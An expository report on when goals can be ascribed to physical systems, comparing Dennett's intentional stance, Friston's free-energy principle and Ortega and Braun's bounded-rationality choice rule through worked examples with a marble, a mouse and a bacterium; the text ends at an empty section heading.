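# Ascribing goals to physical systems: the free-energy principle and utility-based bounded rationality

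## What it means to say that a physical system has a goal

A goal ascription is a claim that some goal explains or predicts what a system does. People often make such claims about one another and about animals, and increasingly about machines. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about for which systems such claims are justified. Two mathematical frameworks bear on this dispute because each gives a procedure for ascribing a goal to a system. According to the free-energy principle, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, one can describe any system with a boundary and characteristic states as minimising a quantity called free energy, and so as if it sought preferred states. Utility-based bounded rationality describes a system as pursuing a stated utility (a number for each outcome) under a limit on how much information it can process.

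Few people would say that a marble rolling back and forth in a bowl until it settles at the bottom wants to be there, and few would object to saying that a mouse heading for cheese wants the cheese. Experts disagree about a thermostat, which switches a boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) recounts that some writers on artificial intelligence count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others reply that a thermostat at most behaves in some ways as if it were one. The same dispute has now resumed over language models, for example when a language-model agent, a text-predicting program connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, repairs a piece of software.

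Some of this disagreement is about words, since "it has a goal" can mean at least three things. It can mean that someone built the system for a purpose, that a goal predicts the system's behaviour well, or that something inside the system represents the goal and causes the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the second meaning precise by defining a system as goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that assuming it optimises that utility predicts its choices.

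One of the three claims can easily be true of a system when another is false. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one alone. Its maker still built it to hold a steady temperature, but that goal now predicts its behaviour worse than guessing would. Nobody built the marble to reach the bottom of the bowl, and nothing in the marble represents the bottom, yet the goal "be as low as possible" predicts where it will stop, though not how it swings on the way. For the language-model agent, the developer's purpose in training it and the user's purpose in giving it a task are both on record. Whether either purpose predicts what the agent does is a separate question, and whether the agent represents either purpose is a third, which behaviour alone may not settle.

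### Dennett's three stances

The prediction claim owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how one might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One could take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. One could instead take the design stance, reading the program and assuming that each part does its job. This stance rests on the notion of function, so it already brings in a purpose. The best programs of 1971 were too complex to predict even this way. The remaining option was the intentional stance, in which one treats the system as a rational agent, ascribes to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For the chess computer, this means asking which move would be most rational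 given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has about the board.

The intentional stance also lets us predict what a mouse will do. If it can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go toward the cheese, and Dennett points out that we need no knowledge of maze experiments to say so. Intentional-stance predictions can fail because a part breaks, as design-stance predictions do, but they can also fail because the system was poorly designed.

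*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) addresses the worry that we can predict the behaviour of anything by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's example is a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because ascribing this belief and desire doesn't help us predict anything. We already knew that it would not move, and we chose them to fit. With people, animals and computers, ascribing beliefs and desires often lets us make predictions we could not otherwise make.

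That answer seems to imply that whether a system has a goal depends on how clever the observer is, and Dennett resists this conclusion. He imagines Martians who can compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. How well the stance works is an objective fact, even though observers choose whether to adopt it.

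Dennett thinks a simple thermostat's "belief" is hardly about temperature, because the same control mechanism, attached to other sensors and switches, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Richer connections to the world narrow what such a belief could be about. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a related test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and a purely physiological account is unlikely to show what these have in common, but the goal does. A simple thermostat has only one routine, so there are no varied behaviours for a goal to unify. This seems to me the best short reason for treating it differently from a mouse. The forum essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance explains the behaviour of language models better than the physical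 or design stance does.

### The as-if approach

McGregor and colleagues belong to a research programme that formalises the intentional stance mathematically. An as-if ascription describes a system as though it had beliefs and goals, but leaves open whether it really has them. To make one, researchers choose a formal theory of rational choice, specify beliefs and a goal, work out what an ideally rational agent would do with them, and compare that with what the system does.

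In this version, the theorist imagines an environment and an event that counts as success, then asks whether the system acts so as to make eventual success as likely as possible. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because it stands for what the system "believes". McGregor and colleagues prove that every system can be interpreted this way, though the interpretation may be trivial. They also prove that for any deterministic system there is an imagined environment in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The construction is simple, since it only requires an environment where any departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible.

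This theorem is a formal version of the lectern example. It means that we cannot distinguish agents from everything else by whether they fit some goal or other. The paper concedes that its framework cannot yet determine which permitted reading is better, and expresses doubt that anyone would learn much from the trivial one.

### Two directions of travel

The two frameworks of this report are both ways of supplying the missing goal, and they work from opposite ends.

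A modeller who uses the free-energy principle derives a system's goal from the states it usually occupies over time. A healthy body keeps its blood sugar within a range, so an observer who checks at random will usually find it there. The modeller treats these typical states as the preferred ones and describes the body as acting to stay in them.

A modeller who uses bounded rationality first assumes a goal, expressed as a utility, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. She then adds a limit on information processing, works out how a system with that utility and limit would choose, and checks this prediction against data on the mouse's choices.

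The free-energy principle and utility-based bounded rationality share a handful of terms, all of which can be illustrated with MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse. The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese on the left or on the right, each with probability one half, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

- A *probability distribution* assigns each possible outcome a probability, with the total equal to 1: here, one half for "cheese on the left" and one half for "cheese on the right".
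- A *policy* gives the probability of each action for each thing the system might observe. The mouse's policy is 0.8 towards the cheese and 0.2 away from it, whichever side the cheese is on.
- A *utility* says how strongly we take the system to favour each outcome. With +1 and −1 as above, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a probability, so improbable events have a high one. In natural logarithms, a step towards the cheese has surprisal 0.22 and a step away has 1.61. The average, 0.50, is the *entropy* of the mouse's choice; a fair coin has 0.69.
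- *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another: the average, under the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between them. From the mouse's 0.8 and 0.2 to a coin toss it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them changes the answer (to 0.22 in this case).

Surprisal and utility are different kinds of quantity. If a mouse is shut in a box without cheese, the outcome that it gets no cheese has probability 1 and therefore surprisal 0, but we would not ordinarily conclude that the mouse prefers that outcome.

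### One name, two free energies

Both frameworks use a quantity called free energy, but they are different theories. The name comes from thermodynamics, where Helmholtz free energy is a system's total energy minus the product of its temperature and entropy, which gives the part of the energy that can do work at constant temperature and volume. Gottwald and Braun (2020) show in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* that models of intelligent behaviour have used this form, an energy term minus an entropy term, for two separate purposes.

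One they call free energy from constraints. Suppose we throw a great many dice and learn only that the average was 2 dots. Which distribution over the six faces should we assume? The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out distribution that still has that average. It works out at roughly 48 per cent for one dot and 25 per cent for two, falling to 2 per cent for six. The same distribution minimises

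F = (expected energy) − (1/β) × (entropy),

where the "energy" is the number of dots and β, the inverse temperature, is whatever number makes the average come out right. In bounded rationality, utility takes the place of energy (with the sign reversed, since one wants more of it), and the cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a default that the system would follow without deliberating. So there is a real trade-off here, between doing well and processing little information, and β sets the rate of exchange.

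Variational free energy has another origin. It is a device for approximating Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence. Say the mouse smells cheese on the left, and that such a smell occurs with probability 0.9 if the cheese is there and 0.1 if it is on the right. Bayes' rule makes "left" 90 per cent likely. The smell itself had an overall probability of one half, so its surprisal is 0.69. Now take any trial belief at all. Its variational free energy equals that surprisal plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trial belief to the correct one:

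F = (surprisal of the observation) + (divergence from the exact answer).

If the mouse still considers both sides equally likely, F is 1.20. If it believes the odds are 90 to 10, F falls to 0.69, its minimum. Variational free energy is thus an upper bound on surprisal, and lowering it makes beliefs more accurate. F is useful in practice because one can compute it without knowing the exact answer beforehand.

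Either expression can be rewritten algebraically as the other. Gottwald and Braun argue that this proves little, because anyone can write the function being approximated as e^(−βE) for some β and call E an "energy". The inference problem gives no reason for such an energy to exist, whereas in the dice problem we know it exists because we measured it.

To model actions, bounded rationality requires a utility. Active inference, the modelling method built on the free-energy principle, requires a distribution over desired outcomes, but the mathematics of variational inference does not determine how to combine this distribution with the system's model of the world. Gottwald and Braun compared several published methods for doing so in simulated grid worlds and found that they produced very different behaviour. They also distinguish process readings, in which the calculation represents what the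 system actually does when it reasons, from as-if readings, in which it only yields a distribution that describes the behaviour. Both frameworks permit the as-if reading, so a successful fit does not by itself support the claim that something inside the system represents a goal.

### What has to come first

Both frameworks can describe the marble too. Gottwald and Braun remark that models of both kinds apply to any system with inputs and outputs, such as a person, a cell or a particle trapped by a physical potential. They conclude that the two frameworks may be languages for describing behaviour more than theories that explain it. If a utility can be just the logarithm of how often something happens, then it too can describe whatever occurs.

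In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) develop this point using reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. They argue that ruling out such goals requires commitments that the behaviour itself doesn't supply, about where the system's boundary lies, which variables could count as causes of its actions, what makes the pursuit of a goal meaningful, and which changes count as adapting. They call the choice of these commitments arbitrary. It may be, but if we make it before observing the behaviour, the predictions that follow can still fail. As Dennett argued about the stances, how well a frame predicts is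 not up to us, even though we choose the frame.

Suppose an observer writes down, before the mouse moves, that it wants cheese, can smell which side the cheese is on, and will choose that side more often than chance. Twenty runs could give strong evidence against her. A second observer watches the mouse walk away from the cheese, then says it wanted to avoid cheese. No run could count against him, because he can always pick a goal that fits what the mouse did. Both observers ascribe a goal to the mouse, but only the first predicts its behaviour. What must an observer specify in advance about the marble, the mouse or the language-model agent for a goal ascription to be capable of being wrong?

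## How the free-energy principle reads preferences from a system's typical states

To derive a goal from a system's typical states, an observer who uses the free-energy principle first specifies how the system moves and where its boundary lies. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what a thing must do if it exists, whereas biologists often ask what it must do in order to exist. They count a thing as existing if it has characteristic states that it keeps returning to, or at least a characteristic way of moving.

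It took years to work out the mathematics behind the free-energy principle after Friston first proposed it. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) recalls realising as a student that the principle was a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations. The derivation in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) is one result of the effort to provide them.

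### Typical states, and a marble in syrup

The derivation starts from a general description of change. Take any set of variables, such as the position of a marble or the chemistry of a cell and its surroundings. Their rate of change has two parts:

(rate of change) = (flow) + (random fluctuations).

The flow is a fixed function of the current state. Da Costa describes the flow as a summary of what we know about the system and the fluctuations as a summary of what we don't.

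The marble in its bowl gives the simplest case. Fill the bowl with syrup, so that the marble creeps back to the bottom without swinging past it, and let random knocks disturb it. If x is its distance from the bottom along one line, then

dx = −kx dt + √(2D) dW.

Here k is the strength of the pull towards the bottom, D is the strength of the knocks, and dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. The pull makes the average of x² shrink at a rate of 2k times its current value, while the knocks make it grow at a rate of 2D. The two balance when the average of x² equals D/k. The marble's position then follows a bell curve centred on the bottom with variance D/k. This unchanging distribution is its steady-state density.

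Let k = 1 and D = 0.25. The variance is then 0.25, and the marble is within one unit of the bottom about 95 per cent of the time. Its surprisal at x is higher than at the bottom by kx²/(2D). At x = 1 the difference is 2 nats (units based on natural logarithms), so the marble is about 7.4 times less likely to be near x = 1 than near the bottom.

The marble's drift at any position is D times the downhill slope of surprisal. At x = 1, for example, surprisal rises outwards at kx/D, or 4 nats per unit of distance. Multiplying that slope by D gives 1, the speed at which the flow carries the marble back. So an observer who knows where the marble usually is, and how hard the knocks are, can work out how it will tend to move from anywhere in the bowl.

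If we call probable states preferred, the marble prefers the bottom, and the 2 nats measure how much less it prefers x = 1. That number depends on the knocks as well as the pull. If D rises to 1, the excess at x = 1 falls to half a nat, even though the marble and the bowl haven't changed. A preference in this sense is therefore a property of the marble and its circumstances together.

This toy model has only one variable, so it has no Markov blanket separating inside from outside, and nothing in it could count as sensing, acting or believing. It shows only how to read a preference off a steady-state density.

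Friston and colleagues use a general form of the link between drift and surprisal, in which a system can circulate along lines of equal surprisal as well as move downhill. For example, of two marbles free to move in two dimensions, one might creep straight back to the bottom while the other always circles clockwise on its way there. Both can have the same steady-state density, and so the same preferred states, even though their motion is visibly different.

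The path-integral paper assigns surprisal to whole paths instead of single states. A path has high surprisal if only large knocks could have produced it, so the most likely path follows the flow with no knocks. On that path, a marble released at x = 1 would be at 0.37 after one unit of time and at 0.14 after two. If it stayed at x = 1 for the first unit of time instead, that stretch would have 1 nat more surprisal than the smooth return. Friston and colleagues write that one can interpret the most likely paths as the "preferred trajectories" that characterise a system.

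Working with paths removes the need to assume a steady state, but it also means using "preferred" even more loosely. A marble sliding down an endless slope never settles, so it has no typical position, but it has a most likely path, which would count as preferred.

### Drawing the boundary

To say anything about beliefs, the observer must separate the system from its surroundings. She sorts the variables into four groups. In the single cell that Friston and his co-authors use as an illustration, the internal states are those of the cell's interior, the sensory states are those of its surface membrane, and the active states are those of the filaments beneath the membrane that move the cell. Everything else is external. The sorting is legitimate only if the flow obeys these rules:

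| The flow of… | may depend on… |
|---|---|
| external states | external, sensory and active states |
| sensory states | external, sensory and active states |
| active states | sensory, active and internal states |
| internal states | sensory, active and internal states |

The random fluctuations on the four groups must also be independent of one another.

External and internal states never appear together in the right-hand column, so they can affect each other only through the sensory and active states. If we knew where everything started and the complete path of the sensory and active states, the internal path would give us no further information about the external path, because any influence between them would already be reflected in the path we knew. This property makes the sensory and active states a Markov blanket.

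In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) describe a Markov blanket as a boundary among variables, which may coincide with a physical surface, as a cell's does, but need not. They argue that without such boundaries, if everything affected everything else as in a gas, we could not speak of any one thing against a background of others.

The observer chooses the variables, but she can choose wrongly, because the couplings between them may not meet the conditions. A single direct influence from outside to inside is enough to violate these conditions, and critics dispute how often real systems meet them.

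### From boundary to belief

The next step attaches beliefs to internal states. For every path the blanket might take, there is a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. If different blanket paths always have different most likely internal paths, we can infer the blanket path from the most likely internal path, and then the distribution over external paths from the blanket path. Friston and colleagues label the internal path with this distribution and interpret it as a belief about the outside.

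To illustrate the labelling with states in place of paths, suppose a simple bacterium has one receptor, which is either bound or unbound, and one internal chemical, which is either high or low. The probability of food nearby is 0.9 when the receptor is bound and 0.2 when it is unbound. The chemical is usually high when the receptor is bound and usually low when it isn't. Because high is the usual state only when the receptor is bound, we label it with the 0.9 probability of food. Similarly, we label the low state with 0.2. If the chemical were usually high in both cases, neither label would fit and the construction would fail.

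According to the path-integral paper, many systems will probably pass this test because many of the possible mappings between spaces of paths are one-to-one. This makes the condition plausible in general but doesn't show that any particular cell or brain meets it.

The probability of 0.9 comes from the statistics of food and receptors, which the observer has to know before she can attach the label to the chemical. The chemical itself doesn't have to resemble that probability in any way. Ramstead and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability distribution, and distinguish this from the ordinary sense, in which a belief has content that can be true or false.

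### The free-energy lemma

The formula for variational free energy, surprisal plus the divergence from the exact answer, also applies to the bacterium. Suppose the receptor is bound, and that when it is bound the chemical is high 95 per cent of the time and low 5 per cent.

- If the chemical is high, its surprisal is 0.05. Its label, a 0.9 probability of food, is exactly right, so the divergence is zero and the free energy is 0.05.
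- If the chemical is low, its surprisal is 3.00. Its label gives food a probability of 0.2 when the right answer is 0.9, which adds a divergence of 1.36 and brings the free energy to 4.36.

(Both totals leave out the surprisal of the receptor being bound, which is the same in either case.) The most likely internal state also has the lowest free energy, because the divergence can never be negative and the labels were chosen to make it zero at that state. More generally, for any path of the blanket, the most likely internal path minimises variational free energy. Friston and his co-authors call this the variational free energy lemma.

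The lemma differs from ordinary variational inference in what makes free energy change. When the mouse that smelled cheese improved its belief, the surprisal of the smell stayed fixed, and free energy fell only because the divergence did. In the lemma, the divergence is already zero along the most likely path, so the slope of free energy there is the slope of surprisal. Friston and colleagues note this difference in their simpler account and ask whether talk of inference is just "teleological window-dressing".

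They answer that, in a system that only senses, the equation for the most likely internal path is the equation of a Bayesian filter. This filter is an algorithm that tracks something hidden from a stream of noisy measurements, as a radar system tracks an aircraft. They claim that this formal link takes the principle beyond "as if" arguments. The link does give "inference" a precise meaning, but it establishes only that two equations match. An equation that engineers use for tracking could also describe a process in which tracking was nobody's purpose.

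### From belief to action

The lemma concerns only the system's internal states. To extend it to action, Friston and his co-authors assume that random fluctuations in the system's sensory, active and internal states are negligible. Its actions then follow exactly from the path of its sensory states. Once we know that path, knowing what happened outside would not help us predict either the system's actions or its internal states. The argument of the lemma therefore applies to actions too, and they also minimise free energy.

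The assumption is most reasonable for large systems, in which random fluctuations average out. For example, single neurons are noisy, but the average response of thousands is stable and repeatable. Where fluctuations matter, the mathematics describes the most likely path or the average over many runs, and any single run may differ.

Free energy depends on how far a system's current belief has moved from its prior one and on how well its sensations agree with the current belief. Actions can change only the second, so they will look like attempts to make predictions come true. Friston and colleagues compare this behaviour to a thermostat's. One might describe a thermostat set to 20 degrees as predicting a reading of 20. When the reading is 17, the boiler runs until it reaches 20.

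Up to this point the construction does not settle which side of the boundary is the agent. The rules in the table stay the same if we swap internal with external and sensory with active, so we could equally describe the surroundings as inferring what goes on inside the bacterium. Friston and colleagues make this point themselves in the simpler account. The path-integral paper breaks the tie with the assumption about fluctuations. If a system's own states follow the flow almost exactly while its surroundings are noisy, the derivation ascribes purposeful-looking action only to the system. (They use conditions of this sort to sort systems into several kinds.)

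### Calling the typical preferred

The preference comes in at the last step. When fluctuations are negligible, one can rewrite the surprisal of a course of action as its expected free energy, which combines cost and information gain. The "cost" is the average surprisal of the sensations that the action brings about. The algebra doesn't depend on reading surprisal as a cost, and Friston and colleagues introduce the word conditionally. If we do read it that way, they say, the most likely actions will look as if they keep expected cost low and gain as much information as possible.

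In the simpler account, the states a system is likely to occupy are by definition characteristic of that system, so minimising surprisal amounts to maximising the value of its state. Ramstead and colleagues reason similarly about systems with a steady state, treating the steady-state density as a set of "prior preferences" that the system looks as if it is trying to bring about. According to Da Costa, when a thing and its environment jointly settle into a steady state, the thing looks as if it is steering both back to a preferred set of states after any disturbance.

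This sounds natural for blood sugar. Living bodies descend from bodies that survived, so the states they usually occupy tend to be good for them, and we would expect bodies to act to stay in those states. But a typical state can also be bad. Someone with chronic pain may feel it on most days of her adult life. Her sensations of pain then have low surprisal, so on this reading she prefers them to rarer sensations.

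A defender can reply that "preferred" is a technical term, just as "belief" is. That is consistent, but then we can't use a claim about someone's preferences to predict their choices, as we normally would. If "she prefers pain" means only that pain is probable, it gives us no reason to expect her to refuse a painkiller.

Another reply would be to measure what is typical over a longer period, or over the whole species. This may rescue the example, but it shows that the observer has to choose the period or population. A patient's typical temperature is 39 degrees during a week of flu but 37 over a year, so which one she "prefers" depends on the period we pick. Friston and his co-authors tie the existence of a thing to a timescale over which its steady-state density stays the same, but a person can be fairly steady over more than one timescale. An observer who picks the period after seeing the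 data can obtain either preference.

### What the principle's proponents claim for it

Proponents of the principle are often more modest about it than its reputation suggests. Friston and colleagues open the simpler account by calling the principle so simple that it is "(almost) tautological". They compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, the rule in physics that a moving body follows a path along which a certain quantity, the action, is stationary. Given a ball's mass and the forces on it, one can use Hamilton's principle to simulate a throw, but not to learn how to throw. They think the free-energy principle, too, cannot be false as mathematics, though it may be testable insofar as its assumptions refer to a particular class of real systems.

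Ramstead and colleagues separate the layers more fully. A principle yields equations of motion, and these yield the behaviour of a particular system once someone supplies its details. Evidence becomes relevant only when a scientist connects the symbols to measurable quantities. They also warn against assuming that physical systems calculate the quantities they minimise. A cell need not compute its free energy, just as a thrown ball does not compute its action. The mathematics requires only that some such quantity vary systematically with the motion.

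The path-integral paper is more cautious than the simpler account about whether systems really make inferences. Friston and colleagues ask there whether minimising free energy explains what happens inside a system or merely describes it. They answer that internal states are unobservable by construction, since only the blanket can be measured, so one can say only that it "looks as if" the inside infers the outside. Neuroscientists do put electrodes into brains, but presumably anything an electrode can measure counts as part of the blanket for that purpose. The caution seems right in any case, because the labels on internal states came from an observer's knowledge of the statistics and would be just as accurate if the system made no use of them.

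### Preferences that the modeller writes

Most people who use these ideas in practice build active-inference models rather than measure a system's steady-state density. The modeller writes down a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the sensations they produce, and includes a preference prior over outcomes. A computer then works out which actions would bring observations into line with that prior.

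Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated arm that produces something like handwriting. The only real external states are the positions of the arm's joints, which obey Newton's laws. The generative model instead contains a series of invisible points that take turns attracting the fingertip, with strengths that rise and fall like populations of predators and prey. The internal states use this model to predict what the arm should feel and see. The active states apply forces to the joints to reduce the difference between prediction and sensation, and the finger traces a run of shapes resembling the letters j and a.

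The simulated world contains no attracting points. The arm writes because the modellers gave it a false model of its surroundings and let its actions make the predictions come true. They also didn't discover the preferred movements by watching the arm. Friston and his co-authors say they specified equations that would produce the behaviour, instead of deriving a steady-state density from a system.

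For the mouse, a modeller might write a preference prior that gives "cheese" a probability of 0.9 and "no cheese" 0.1, so their surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30 nats. Suppose that following the smell leads to the cheese nine times in ten and going the other way leads to it once in ten. The expected surprisal is then 0.33 nats for following the smell and 2.08 for going the other way. Both moves would show the mouse equally well where the cheese was, so their information gain is the same, and the model favours following the smell because its expected surprisal is lower.

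Inferring the mouse's preference from its typical outcomes could give a different answer. If the experimenter takes the cheese away in four runs out of five, the typical outcome is no cheese, and an observer who equates typical with preferred gets a prior of 0.2 for cheese and 0.8 for none. The modeller who wrote 0.9 is instead making a claim about what the mouse's choices aim at, and that claim doesn't follow from the record of outcomes.

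Her claim can also turn out to be wrong, provided she fixes the prior before the runs. Friston and colleagues say in the simpler account that committing to a specific generative model can count as committing to a specific and falsifiable theory. If the mouse keeps walking away from the smell of cheese, the modeller must give up the prior or some other part of her model. She can keep the free-energy principle, which would have let her write down the opposite preference just as easily.

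## How bounded rationality tests a stated utility, and what happens when the utility is left open

To test a stated utility, a modeller needs a rule that converts it into predicted choices. Ortega and Braun (2012) derive one in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their opening example is an antelope choosing which way to flee from a predator. The predator would probably eat the antelope before it had considered every possible path. A decision-maker therefore has to weigh how good an option is against the effort of finding it.

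### The choice rule

Ortega and Braun measure that effort by treating a decision as a change from one probability distribution to another. Deliberation changes the system's default policy, p0, into the policy it acts on, p. They assume that the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were beforehand, that less probable results take more effort, and that effort adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. For example, narrowing eight equally likely options to one takes log 8 units of effort, and halving them three times takes the same amount, 3 × log 2.

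The system then chooses the policy that maximises

(expected utility) − (1/β) × (divergence of p from p0),

or in symbols Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p0(a)]. So 1/β is the price, in units of utility, of moving one nat away from the default. The policy that strikes the best balance is

p*(a) = p0(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for U(a) and substitute the result into the objective. The terms containing p0 cancel, which leaves

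(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × (divergence of p from p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimal policy for any positive β.

If the mouse has a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, and its default is a coin toss, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2β)) of going towards the cheese, which is 80 per cent when β is 0.69. At that β, each nat of divergence from the default subtracts 1.44 units of utility, and three possible policies compare as follows.

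| Policy | Expected utility | Information cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Always go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under this price, perfect accuracy is worth no more to the mouse than tossing a coin.

As β shrinks towards zero, the information penalty for departing from the default becomes prohibitive, and the mouse keeps tossing its coin whatever the utility. As β grows without limit, that penalty vanishes, and the mouse always takes the best option, as a perfectly rational agent would. Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative. A strongly negative value describes an "anti-rational" actor who always picks the worst option.

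A mouse presumably doesn't solve this optimisation problem, which is harder than the one it was trying to simplify. Gottwald and Braun point out that solving the harder problem would use resources too, which would create a still harder problem, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by supposing that the decision-maker cannot reason about its own limits. It draws options at random, remembers the best so far, and stops when its resources run out. Over many such searches, an observer sees a spread of choices, and β represents the number of draws.

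### What would refute a stated utility

Suppose a chamber has three doors, with nothing behind the first, one crumb behind the second and two behind the third. An observer assumes that the mouse values crumbs in proportion to their number, so she assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2. She also assumes that it would use the doors equally often by default. She leaves β open because she doesn't know how carefully this mouse chooses.

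Her hypothesis still makes a definite prediction. Each extra crumb multiplies a door's probability by e^β, so the ratio of the one-crumb door's probability to the empty door's must equal the ratio of the two-crumb door's to the one-crumb door's. If β is 0.69, for instance, the empty, one-crumb and two-crumb doors have probabilities of about 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

The mouse actually chooses the empty door with probability 0.2, the one-crumb door with 0.2 and the two-crumb door with 0.6. The ratio of the one-crumb probability to the empty-door probability is 1, which requires β to be 0. The ratio of the two-crumb probability to the one-crumb probability is 3, which requires β to be 1.10. No single value of β gives both ratios, so the hypothesis is wrong.

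She needs enough data to find this out. Her hypothesis fits best at β = 0.64, which gives probabilities of about 0.15, 0.29 and 0.55. If she watches 20 choices and counts 4, 4 and 12, a standard likelihood-ratio test gives her no good reason to reject the hypothesis. With 1,000 independent choices and counts of 200, 200 and 600, a mismatch that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times if the hypothesis were true.

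With only two doors, she would have learned almost nothing. Any split between an empty door and a one-crumb door fits some β, as long as the mouse sometimes uses each. If she requires β to be positive, only a preference for the empty door would refute her hypothesis. Choices among n options give n − 1 independent frequencies, and fitting β uses one, which leaves n − 2 to test the hypothesis. The 80 per cent mouse therefore offers weak support for the cheese hypothesis, because we chose β to match that figure.

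Two options could provide a stronger test if β is held fixed while the stakes change. If a difference in utility of 2 makes the mouse prefer the cheese by 4 to 1, then doubling the difference should make it prefer the cheese by 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of the time. Another approach is to derive β instead of fitting it. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues propose an active-inference model in which a unique value of β minimises free energy. In this model, β expresses the agent's confidence in its own behaviour and is higher when the agent's goals are within reach. If β can be derived this way, even two options could test a preference, though a failed test might be due to an error in the account of confidence.

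The same uncertainty affects the three doors, because the data refuted a utility, a default and a particular cost of information taken together. Consider a mouse that sniffs at a random door, then at another random door (possibly the same one), and goes through whichever had more crumbs. It chooses the empty door one time in nine, the one-crumb door three times in nine and the two-crumb door five times in nine. The successive ratios are 3 and 1.67, so again no β fits. Yet this mouse takes more crumbs over fewer whenever it notices the difference. Ortega and Braun prove that the choices of such a searcher and those of their rule converge exponentially fast as the number of draws grows, but with two draws the gap is easy to detect. A modest misfit therefore does not show that the mouse has no interest in crumbs, since she may have the wrong account of how the mouse is limited.

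The predictions also depend on the default. Under the choice rule with a uniform default, adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the others. Suppose the 80 per cent mouse has one door to an empty room and one to the cheese, and the experimenter opens another door to the same cheese. The mouse should now choose each cheese door four times as often as the empty room, and so find the cheese 89 per cent of the time. If it still finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, she could keep the utility she ascribed by changing the default to one half for the empty room and one quarter for each cheese door. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that critics have objected to choice rules of this kind because they fix these ratios, and reply that a new set of options may change both p0 and β. This is plausible for real animals, but unless the experimenter says beforehand how p0 and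 β will change, she can use the reply to explain away almost any failure.

### Solving for the utility

Now suppose the observer doesn't state a utility at all. She records how often the mouse uses each door and asks which utility would make that behaviour optimal. Rearranging the choice rule gives the answer directly:

U(a) = (1/β) log[p(a)/p0(a)] + a constant.

For the three doors with β = 1, this gives utilities of 0, 0 and ln 3 (about 1.10). Putting them back into the rule gives weights of 1, 1 and 3, and so probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which exactly match the data that refuted another utility.

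Some set of utilities was bound to fit the mouse's choices, because the formula works for every policy that gives some probability to exactly the options that the default does. (An option the mouse never takes would need a utility of minus infinity, which the rule can only approach.) A mouse that preferred the empty door, or one that chose doors by the phase of the moon, would also count as making the best possible trade-off between its utility and its information costs. Once one utility is set to zero, the observer has two utilities to adjust and two independent frequencies to match, so no frequency is left over to test the fit.

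She can't measure the strength of the mouse's desires this way either, because a strong desire that the mouse follows loosely predicts the same choices as a weak one that it follows closely. For example, utilities of 0, 0 and 2.20 with β = 0.5 predict the same choices as 0, 0 and 1.10 with β = 1. Ortega and Braun give a general formula for changing the utility to offset any change in β while the policy and default stay fixed.

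She can still learn something from the fitted utility by applying it to new cases. It implies that the mouse doesn't care about a single crumb but does care about two. If she closes the two-crumb door, the mouse should divide its choices equally between the other two. If she closes the empty door instead, it should choose two crumbs three times in four. If she hurries it, which should lower β, the two-crumb door should lose some of its lead, but the other two doors should stay equally popular whatever the new β is. Any of these predictions could fail. The perfect fit to the original data is no evidence for them, because the utility would have fit whether or not the mouse cared about crumbs.

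Economists have long faced this problem when they infer preferences from purchases. According to Gottwald and Braun, they usually infer a utility only if a person's choices in different situations satisfy certain consistency conditions. These conditions usually have to be strong to guarantee a unique utility. For example, they may rule out any effect of history or context, or the possibility that someone has several objectives at once. Without such conditions, Gottwald and Braun write, utility becomes a generic concept, like probability.

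### Rewards that depend on what comes next

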